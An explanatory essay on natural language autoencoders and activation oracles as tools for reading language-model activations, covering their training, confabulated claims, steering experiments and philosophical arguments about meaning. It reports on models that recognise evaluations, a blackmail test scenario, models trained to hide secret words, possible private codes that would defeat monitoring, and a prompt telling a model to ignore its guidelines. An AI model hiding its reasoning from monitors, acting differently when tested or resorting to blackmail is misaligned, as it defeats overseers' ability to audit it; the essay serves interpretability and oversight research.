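A probe's score measures one named property, so researchers at least know what to check it against. A verbalizer can write about anything, and nobody has a set of correct descriptions of activations to train it on. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, train the verbalizer without such a set by rewarding it when a second model can reconstruct the activation from its text.

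### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves of the autoencoder from copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe the semantic content of a vector in four or five snippets of text. The activation replaces one token's vector in this prompt, and the verbalizer then generates its text one token at a time.

The other half, the reconstructor, gets the text but not the activation. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned calculation then turns its last vector into an estimate of the activation.

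Before comparing the two, the software scales every activation to a length of 1. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor's estimate is (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is:

(0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.08

The loss L is the average squared error over many activations and texts. If h is an activation and ĥ is its estimate, then:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, which compares the loss with how widely the activations vary around their mean, h̄:

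FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If the loss is 0.08 and the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.2 = 0.6. A reconstructor that always output the mean would score 0, and one that made no errors would score 1.

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce the squared error. The verbalizer learns by trial and error instead, because its output is a series of separate words. It chooses words partly at random, so it can write different texts for the same activation. For the open models, it writes several texts per activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest errors more likely. If three texts lead to errors of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write texts like the first and less likely to write texts like the last.

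### Summaries written by Claude

An untrained copy of the target model is a poor verbalizer because it has never received a middle-layer activation where a token's vector normally goes. The copies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried wrote nonsense. They therefore began with a "warm start" stage, in which they cut ordinary text off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description.

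Claude saw only the text, not the activation, so its summaries were guesses about what a model would make of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The warm start typically produced an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persisted throughout training.

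A penalty also helps to keep the text readable. It uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In this type of training, the comparison is usually with an earlier version of the same model. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the warm-started verbalizer gave "jacket" and "coat" a probability of 0.5 each, and it now gives "jacket" 0.9 and "coat" 0.1. The divergence is:

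0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The penalty would be the same if the verbalizer had moved equally far toward "coat". It discourages gibberish, but it doesn't favor the true word.

### Whether the text has to mean anything

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the text a natural-language representation of the activation, but they note that the reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable or to have any semantic relation to the activation's content. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

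These statements are compatible if "representation" just means something that preserves information, as it often does in machine learning. But if a representation must be capable of being false, the text must get its content from something other than the reconstruction score. A verbalizer could write "cheese" wherever it now writes "train" without changing the loss, as long as the reconstructor learned to reverse the substitution. Šekrst and Geld base their main objection to the method on this difference between recovering an activation and describing it.

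Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly in each case, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or word order. It doesn't rule out a verbalizer that is consistently wrong, because a reconstructor that had learned to treat "cheese" as a sign of trains might do the same with "fromage".

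Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested what happens when a verbalizer starts out wrong. They trained autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, varying only Claude's summaries between them. For one autoencoder, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text. They called a verbalizer's claim "plausible" if Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it fitted the text.

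| Claude's summaries | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one wrote hardly anything plausible. A few correct details may explain this. Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, even when it was supposed to make everything up. Zhang and Turner also trained an autoencoder only on the final paragraphs of normal summaries, which describe the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

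In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training on reconstruction removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and training does not penalize it when it does.

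These results come from one small model and a small training set. Zhang and Turner's normal verbalizer was also much less accurate than Anthropic's verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6, despite having a higher FVE (0.70 versus 0.61).

### Changing a rhyme by editing the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer's words correspond to anything that affects the target model's behavior. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text for the line break between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit.

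The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, then added a scaled copy of the difference between the two estimated activations to the target model's activation at the line break. With a large enough shift, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

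This is evidence that the activation's "rabbit" direction, as the reconstructor has learned it, affects the rhyme. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the text. The researchers left the false phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in both versions of the text, so subtracting one estimate from the other would have removed most of its effect. The edit could therefore have worked just as well whether or not the phrase was true.

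A shift that came from the word "mouse" might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and used the difference to shift one activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random shift. Neither word is a number, so the edit probably changed something that the model used to choose its answer. But the model's behavior on this prompt depended on small details, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

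### A reply in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian even for tokens before "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The verbalizer's texts referred to the language of the reply well before the reply began, and almost never to other foreign languages.

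The texts suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. They later found such examples.

The discovery strongly supports their hypothesis about what caused the behavior, but it gives less support to the claim that the model had a view about the user. The model might have learned from the faulty examples to switch languages whenever a prompt read like a translation, without representing anything about the user's first language. In either case, the references to Russian would be natural signs of the coming reply, and they led the researchers to the faulty data.

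### False claims that help reconstruction

A verbalizer's claims tend to be less accurate the more specific they are. According to Zhang and Turner, 64 percent of the claims about themes from Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 were plausible, compared with 28 percent of those that named an entity and 24 percent of those that gave a detail. For example, one claim was that a passage about Korean historical records referred to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the verbalizer's texts for neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

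Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they could use the reconstructor to identify false claims. They deleted one claim at a time from a text and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. The results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

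A false claim would plausibly help the reconstructor if it is related to the passage. For example, the title of a Korean chronicle indicates that the passage is about Korean history, even if the passage never mentions that chronicle.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but other researchers have found that accuracy fell. In Zhang and Turner's normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims dropped from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also reports that unsupported details increase under the standard training method. The studies used different models, so their results may not conflict. They report only one gain in accuracy from training on reconstruction, and it was tiny. In the autoencoder that Zhang and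 Turner started on false summaries, the share of plausible claims rose from 0.08 percent to 0.7 percent.

Other kinds of training can make a verbalizer's text more accurate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially after 50 added training steps in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. With this reward used throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. Chen proposes scoring a text by how well it predicts the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single activation, and reports that this limits the growth of false claims.

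If training determines a readout's function, the reward for true claims gives the text a new function. When a verbalizer has only the reconstruction reward, its text is supposed to help the reconstructor, so "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" might count as a success. With the added reward, it counts as an error. But the added reward covers only claims that someone can check against the input, so the text's new function is to be true about the input, not about what the target model believes.

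### Checking evaluation awareness without an answer key

Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the verbalizer's text changed when that belief should change. For each conversation, they selected 50 random tokens from the model's responses, ran the verbalizer on them, and used another language model to judge whether each text referred to a test. They counted a conversation as showing awareness if any of the 50 texts did. Two of the researchers judged 186 texts by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 percent of them.

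They changed the conditions in three ways:

- They compared tests with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of conversations on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, the model's own responses never mentioned being tested.
- They shifted the model's activations along a direction obtained by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't. On all six tests they tried, shifting toward awareness increased the verbalizer's references to testing and shifting away reduced them.
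- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run an experiment. References to testing fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences were too small to mean much.

These results make it likely that the verbalizer's references to testing depend on something in the activations that differs between tests and real use. The experiment with shifted activations is weaker evidence of what the model normally believes, because the researchers added the difference that the verbalizer then reported.

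The percentages aren't estimates of how strongly the model believes it is being tested, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. They also depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If each text had a chance of only 1 in 1,000 of mentioning a test, and the texts were independent, the method would flag about 5 percent of conversations:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

The method can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model stated this suspicion in its responses more often than the verbalizer indicated it. Even the verbalizer's texts for tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention a test.

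### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle receives one or more activations and a question in English, and is trained on the correct answer. The roughly one million training examples are of three kinds: questions about the instructions in a system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether it is positive), and requests to predict the tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. The researchers know the correct answers because they have the text.

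An activation oracle is trained on labelled answers, so a wrong answer counts as an error even if it would help someone reconstruct the activation. If labels determine function, telling the truth is more plausibly the function of an activation oracle than of a verbalizer trained through reconstruction. But the oracle's labels, like a truth probe's, record facts about texts rather than how the target model interprets them.

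Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could find information that wasn't in the text. They used versions of the model Gemma-2-9B that researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle's wrong answers are hard to recognize because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty.

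The question can also suggest an answer. If researchers had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, it could have guessed "yes" without finding anything about Russian in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to a verbalizer's unprompted mention of Russian. When they trained their own oracles, small changes to a question's wording changed the scores by up to 10 percent.

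An oracle can also learn to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained oracles on the activations of these models. One might expect an oracle that had learned from the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". It was worse. In the clearest case, models that gave hints and had learned only from examples of this game, the results were:

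| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

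The information still reached the oracle. A linear probe could identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made it more likely to give the right answer. Perhaps the secret word left a trace in all the oracle's training activations but didn't help it answer any training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Training on reconstruction may have removed the sentence about Carthage for a similar reason.

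Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one underlying model and five artificial secrets. But if an oracle doesn't mention a concept, an auditor can't conclude that the activation contains no trace of it.

### What a verbalizer can write without the activation

A verbalizer can also write something true for the wrong reason. If the target model reads "United States" and the verbalizer writes "dollar", the answer might come from the target model's knowledge. Or the activation might have conveyed only that the text mentioned the United States, and the verbalizer supplied the currency from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments designed to separate these explanations. The paper calls information "privileged" if people can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

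The study covered two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, but not natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary language model without training it further. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations, as activation oracles do.

On a set of questions like the one about the dollar, LIT answered 64 percent correctly with Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes answered 38 percent. Llama also answered 64 percent correctly when given the original text instead of an activation. The researchers then trained a model to recover the text from the activations. When Llama received the recovered text, it did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the input text.

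Li and colleagues next invented people with made-up names and attributes, such as a favorite food, and trained a target model on their biographies. The target model then read a prompt that mentioned one of these people but not the attribute in question. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies, so it could answer reliably only if it got the information from the activations. Both methods answered every question wrong.

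After the researchers trained the verbalizer on the same invented facts, it began to answer correctly, even when the target model hadn't learned them. In that case, LIT named the right favorite food 45 percent of the time. Li and colleagues say that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. A few of these answers could have been lucky guesses, but many must have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

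This could also affect natural language autoencoders, whose verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and so contains the same information. In the auditing game, the target model had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, and the verbalizer's output sometimes mentioned that study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer's starting weights contained information from these documents. The activation might have encoded the study, or something vaguer that the verbalizer associated with the study through its own weights. The difference may not matter to an auditor who wants to find out what the model learned in training, since both models got the information from the same training, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at that token.

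Other experiments show that verbalizers do get some information from activations. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the test with invented people and used oracles that had never seen the biographies. On open models, the oracles' accuracy was about 14 percent, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained model. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35 percent.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave verbalizers activations that no text had produced. For the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", for example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Across four models, the verbalizers named the missing word, here "queen", in 80 to 87 percent of their texts, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. A verbalizer that only recovered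 the input text couldn't do this, because there was no input to recover. The verbalizers may still have used their own knowledge of which words go together.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how well Qwen3-8B could identify an essay writer's native language, a book's period or a blogger's age group from a verbalizer's text and from the original document. With nearly all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from the verbalizer's text. So Qwen got something from the text that it couldn't get from the document. The document did contain the clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the document alone.

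The verbalizer was also less useful for predicting behavior. The same paper cites Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of this kind were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's response.

### Five causes of one sentence

In the blackmail test, the verbalizer produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". At least five things could have contributed to it.

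| Cause | What it could have contributed | How researchers could test this |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | Whatever distinguished this moment from others, such as an unlikely plot or a belief about being tested | Make the scenario more realistic and run the verbalizer again |
| The verbalizer's prompt | The demand for a description of the vector's content, whatever the vector is | Change the instructions |
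| The warm-start examples | The habit of presenting features of a text as a model's thoughts | Retrain with different summaries, as Zhang and Turner did |
| The penalty | Fluent English close to the verbalizer's earlier style | Retrain with a weaker penalty |
| The verbalizer's prior knowledge | Familiarity with safety tests and with stories about people manipulating AI systems | Use a verbalizer that knows more or less than the target model, as Li and colleagues did |

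The reconstruction reward also shaped the verbalizer's weights, and chance affected which words it chose.

Once a verbalizer is trained, its output varies from one text to the next only because of the activation and chance. If "constructed scenario" appears much more often in its output for tests than for real use, and there are enough texts to make chance unlikely, the difference must come from the activations. But the activation might have encoded only that the story was implausible, and the verbalizer might have added a designer, a motive and the word "me" to the sentence.

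## Whether a verbalizer's text is about the state that caused it

An activation of the target model was one cause of the verbalizer's sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Šekrst and Geld argue that a verbalizer's training gives no reason to believe such a sentence as a description of the activation, because a text can help the reconstructor recover the activation and still be false.

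### Identifying and characterizing clauses

Šekrst and Geld invent a description with two clauses. An identifying clause picks out the state as the one that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A characterizing clause explains that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The reconstruction score measures only how closely the reconstructor's estimate matches the activation.
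2. A description can produce a close match if it contains enough information to pick out the activation, whether or not it is right about what the activation does in the computation.
3. So a description can score well while misdescribing what the activation does.
4. A good score therefore supports the identifying clause but leaves the characterizing clause unchecked.

Suppose the activation comes from a bank's letter rejecting a loan application, and the identifying clause alone gives a reconstruction error of 0.08. Adding the clause about softening bad news might lower the error to 0.07. Replacing that clause with Šekrst and Geld's false alternative, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might lower it to 0.06 if words about class happen to move the reconstruction toward activations for text about money. The false description would then have the best score. Researchers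 could test the two descriptions by suppressing the state. If the model's letters became blunter, that would support the clause about bad news and not the one about social class.

Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police lineup, where a witness can describe a man well enough for the police to pick him out without knowing what he did on the night of the crime. The witness may also misremember his black coat as navy and still lead the police to the right man. Similarly, the autoencoder that Zhang and Turner started on false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as their normal one, although hardly any of its claims fitted the text. A good score is therefore evidence that a description picks out the activation, but not that the state fires on the words mentioned in the identifying clause.

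But Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to the characterizing clause. What an activation does depends partly on what it encodes. If it encodes a plan to end a line with "rabbit", a text that mentions the plan should help the reconstructor. They concede in a footnote that characterizing words can move the estimate. The score may therefore be weak evidence for some characterizing clauses. The claim-removal test doesn't show how weak, because, as they point out, the researchers removed only claims about the input text.

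### Two conditions on a report

Šekrst and Geld hold that a report is evidence about a state only if the state causes the report and the report is about the state. In their view, a natural language autoencoder meets the first condition, because a causal chain leads from the activation to the text, but it does not address whether the text is about the activation.

They take these conditions from an earlier paper about what chatbots tell people about themselves. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) put questions about consciousness to versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, from many stages of its training. The finished version denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 replies. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, with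 walks by a river and jogs through a park.

Šekrst also traced where the denials came from. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred an estimated 0.28 times per billion tokens in the general text that OLMo 2 first learned from, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that its developers used later. The wording therefore came from training, whatever state the model was in when it used the phrase. Šekrst and Geld extend the point to verbalizers, which are also language models and learned to write descriptions from another model's summaries.

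The causation condition in the earlier paper requires the state that a report describes to help cause the report. A causal chain from an activation to the text is not enough. Šekrst illustrates the condition with a recording of someone saying that it is raining. The recording has the same content as the original remark, but listeners can't learn today's weather from it, because today's weather didn't affect it. We can test a report by asking whether it would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same.

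By this standard, Šekrst and Geld concede too much. The activation helps cause the verbalizer's text, but the text describes a decision to soften bad news. If the model made no such decision, then no such decision caused the text. Unless the activation is, or encodes, that decision, the causal chain from activation to text doesn't show that the decision caused the text, and whether the activation is or encodes it is what is in dispute.

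The reference condition changed more between the papers. The earlier version requires that the word "I" in a report refer to the system that produced the report, while the later version requires that the report be about the state. These requirements differ because a chatbot's "I" could refer to the chatbot even if nothing connected the rest of the sentence with any of its states.

Šekrst and Geld add that only an independent check, such as an intervention, can confirm that a characterizing clause is about the state. But an intervention tests whether the clause is true. The forecast "It will rain in Zagreb tomorrow" is about Zagreb before anyone checks the weather, and still is if the day is dry. Similarly, an intervention can refute the clause about bad news only if the clause is already about the state, so something other than the intervention must make it about the state.

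### Trademark and copyright

Kevin Denamganaï's draft paper *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* experimentally tests part of Šekrst and Geld's argument. It examines whether a verbalizer's text can show which of several competing accounts of an activation is true.

Denamganaï recorded one activation of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each of 40 conversations and used a publicly released verbalizer to describe it. Denamganaï then compared each description with a rival by running both through the reconstructor, which estimates an activation from text, and choosing the one whose estimate was closer to the real activation. This test is generous because the reconstructor was trained together with the verbalizer, and because the comparison uses the activation itself, which a human overseer never sees.

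When the rivals were descriptions of activations from other conversations, eight for each of the 40, the original description won all 320 comparisons. Other rivals came from a language model that changed a single claim in the original. In one conversation, for example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a text about a user's questions on trademark compliance. Against rivals of this kind, the original won only 60.2 percent of the time, averaged over 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 points. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the result is about 1.5 standard errors above chance:

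(60.2 − 50) / 6.7 ≈ 1.5

If the originals had no real advantage, a result at least this high would occur about 6 percent of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the reconstructor favors true claims slightly or not at all.

The geometry explains why a single false claim costs so little. The reconstructor's estimates already miss the real activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the estimate by about 1.6 degrees, but nearly at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error would be roughly:

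√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

Denamganaï found that rival descriptions with one false claim, in nearly the same words as the original, increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases, which changed more words but kept every claim, increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording a description therefore increased the error more than making one of its claims false.

These results come from one released autoencoder, and they depend on the assumption that the originals are true. Denamganaï didn't verify this, and Zhang and Turner found few plausible claims in texts from a verbalizer for a closely related model. If a user had asked about patents, "trademark" and "copyright" would both be false, and neither should win the comparison. Mistakes like this in the originals would move the result toward 50 percent even if the reconstructor were good at recognizing truth.

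The experiment also covers only claims that can be checked against the conversation transcript, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. These are mostly what Šekrst and Geld would call identifying clauses. Denamganaï points out that the results don't show whether the reconstructor would do better or worse with claims about what the model plans or intends.

### Whose conventions fix the meaning

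Denamganaï analyzes verbalizers with signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced to explain how signals get their meaning. In each game, a speaker observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A listener sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both get a reward if the action suits the state. Lewis proposed that a signal's meaning is just the convention the two players settle into.

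Suppose there are two states, one involving rabbits and one involving trains, and the signals are "rabbit" and "train". The players succeed every time if they use the words as English speakers do, or if the speaker sends "train" for rabbits and "rabbit" for trains and the listener responds accordingly. The rewards don't favor either convention, so within the game "train" could mean rabbits.

Training an autoencoder is a game of this kind, with the verbalizer as the speaker and the reconstructor as the listener. In oversight, the listener is instead a person who has to decide which account of the activation is true. The verbalizer was trained to produce text for the reconstructor, and nothing in that training required the text to rule out competing accounts.

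A word can be correct under the conventions shared by the verbalizer and reconstructor but false under those of English. For example, the reconstructor responds to "trademark" and "copyright" in almost the same way, so under the shared conventions both words may mean something like "intellectual property". "Copyright" would then be a good signal for a conversation about trademarks, even though it is false in English.

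Denamganaï expected the verbalizer and reconstructor to have developed private conventions. To test for them, Denamganaï had an outside model reword 60 descriptions without changing their meaning. The typical rewording moved the reconstructor's estimate 2.1 percent as far as substituting the description of a different activation did, and shuffling the original words moved it 15.2 percent as far. But about 5 percent of the rewordings moved it more than 25 percent as far, and Denamganaï found no way to recognize them by reading the text.

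The reconstructor therefore responds to most English synonyms alike, which makes a secret vocabulary unlikely. But the outside model and the verbalizer came from the same family and learned much of their English from the same text, so they may use some words in the same unusual ways. The test also can't detect a convention that makes fewer distinctions than English does. For example, a reconstructor that treated all legal terms about ownership alike would still do very well on synonyms.

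### Steering with edited text

A defender of verbalizers can reply that their words must be related to what activations do, because researchers can change the target model's behavior by editing the words. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, the model's rhyme often changed to match.

Šekrst and Geld answer that the edited word only leads the reconstructor to different activations. The target model's behavior, not the reconstruction score, showed what those activations do. A word that led to the same activations but misdescribed them would have had the same score.

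That is a fair defense of their argument about the score, but it also means accepting that researchers can check some characterizing clauses. Šekrst and Geld propose a procedure for doing so. Researchers would edit a clause and see whether the reconstructor's estimate changed. If it didn't, they would mark the clause as unverified. If it did, they would add the difference between the two estimates to the target model's activation and observe the effect. For the clause about bad news, they might change "soften" to "state bluntly" and see whether the letters became blunter.

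Such a test can mislead if researchers observe the wrong behavior. Šekrst discusses an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who compared activations for replies that claimed consciousness with activations for replies that denied it, then steered models along the difference. The models' claims about consciousness changed accordingly. Šekrst objects that the difference encoded a tendency to produce one kind of report rather than the other, so the experiment showed only that this tendency affects the reports. A similar objection applies to the change in the rhyme. Blunter letters would be better evidence, as long as they didn't just repeat the word "bluntly".

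Even if the test succeeded, other descriptions, such as general politeness, would remain possible until further tests ruled them out. Steering can show that one description is better than another, but only if the descriptions already mean something. It doesn't explain how the verbalizer's sentence came to mean that the model is softening bad news.

### Whether language-model text means anything

The obvious explanation is that the sentence is in English, and English words have public meanings. "White jacket" means a white jacket whoever or whatever writes it, so the phrase is false if nobody in the passage wears one. This assumes that a language model's output means what it would mean if a person had written it, which some philosophers deny.

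In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

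They extend the argument from ambiguous words to all words. Following Lewis, they note that the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. A speaker's beliefs and intentions connect the marks with the conventions of English. These attitudes don't have to be conscious, as long as a thought about flying mammals explains why Sita says "bat".

Hattangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that language models lack even these attitudes. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. This is true of the token's initial vector, but each layer adds information from earlier tokens, so the activations at "bat" can differ in the two texts. A stronger reason is that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so in their view any beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, not about bats.

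Other philosophers think a word's history can give it meaning without an intention. Hattangadi and Schoubye describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen about a student, Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. The name refers to Peano when she uses it because she got it from people who used it for him. Language models also get their words from people who used them meaningfully. Lederman and Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, whose copies of a book are meaningful although the machine intends nothing.

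Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word also requires an intention. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name then refers to the aardvark, because the owner doesn't intend to use it as other people do. A photocopy inherits the original's meaning only because the copier leaves the text largely unchanged, whereas a language model composes new text.

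Hattangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would plausibly have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that language models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning. But a photocopier would also make the same marks in both communities, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. The example fits the opposing view just as well, since it suggests that an output's meaning depends on the community that uses the words and not on the machine.

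The aardvark case is also weaker than it looks, because it shows only that a new intention can separate a word from its usual meaning. A word might still keep that meaning when nobody intends anything by it. A verbalizer that writes "jacket" hasn't given the word a new use, so there is some reason to read it in its usual sense.

It is harder to settle this way what words such as "me" and "this" refer to. In English, "me" refers to whoever is speaking. In "designed to manipulate me", the speaker could be the verbalizer, which wrote the sentence, or the copy of Claude that had the chance to blackmail an engineer. Readers assume the latter, but the rules of English don't require it. Šekrst's question about what "I" refers to therefore applies to verbalizers as well as chatbots.

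If Hattangadi and Schoubye are right, the text is still usable in research. They use the term "ersatz meaning" for the meaning people give to words by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. If an ant's trail happened to spell "A bat is stuck in the window", someone who found it might read it as English while knowing that the ant had said nothing. On this view, the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" makes no claim, but it would be false if someone asserted it about the passage. Researchers could count such phrases and get the same confabulation rate as before. The rate would measure how often readers would be wrong if they believed the text.

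### What the designers intend

The designers of a verbalizer have intentions, even if the verbalizer doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbalizer's texts explanations, and they prompt it for the semantic content of a vector. Perhaps the designers' intentions make the texts about activations, just as a gauge maker's intentions make a fuel gauge's reading about fuel.

This reply works better combined with the previous one. The designers have never seen most of the texts, so they can't have intended a particular meaning for each sentence. But they can intend the verbalizer's output, whatever it turns out to be, to count as an English description of the activation that went in. That general intention makes the text a description of this activation, and English determines how the text describes it. Hattangadi and Schoubye might still object that an ambiguous sentence needs a more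 specific intention, but many of the verbalizer's phrases are clear enough in context.

However, the designers' intentions don't all agree. Šekrst and Geld note that Anthropic announced the method as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. Putting a thought into words is different from describing it. If someone thinks a shop is closed, "The shop is closed" puts her thought into words and is true if the shop is closed, while "She thinks the shop is closed" describes her thought and is true even if the shop is open.

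The difference affects whether the sentence from the blackmail test is true. If the sentence expresses a thought of Claude's, at least the part about a constructed scenario is true, because researchers did construct the scenario. If it describes Claude, it is true only if Claude was having such a thought, which nobody has established. A reader who knows the scenario was artificial could easily mistake the sentence's accuracy about the scenario for accuracy about Claude.

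Anthropic also advises people to read the texts for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating them as hypotheses to verify by other means. Readers who follow this advice should have less confidence in a text, but the text still has content, since a hypothesis can be false too. Šekrst and Geld doubt that the advice helps where it matters most, as with hidden objectives or a model's awareness of being tested, because there may be no other way to verify the hypothesis.

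### The confabulation dilemma

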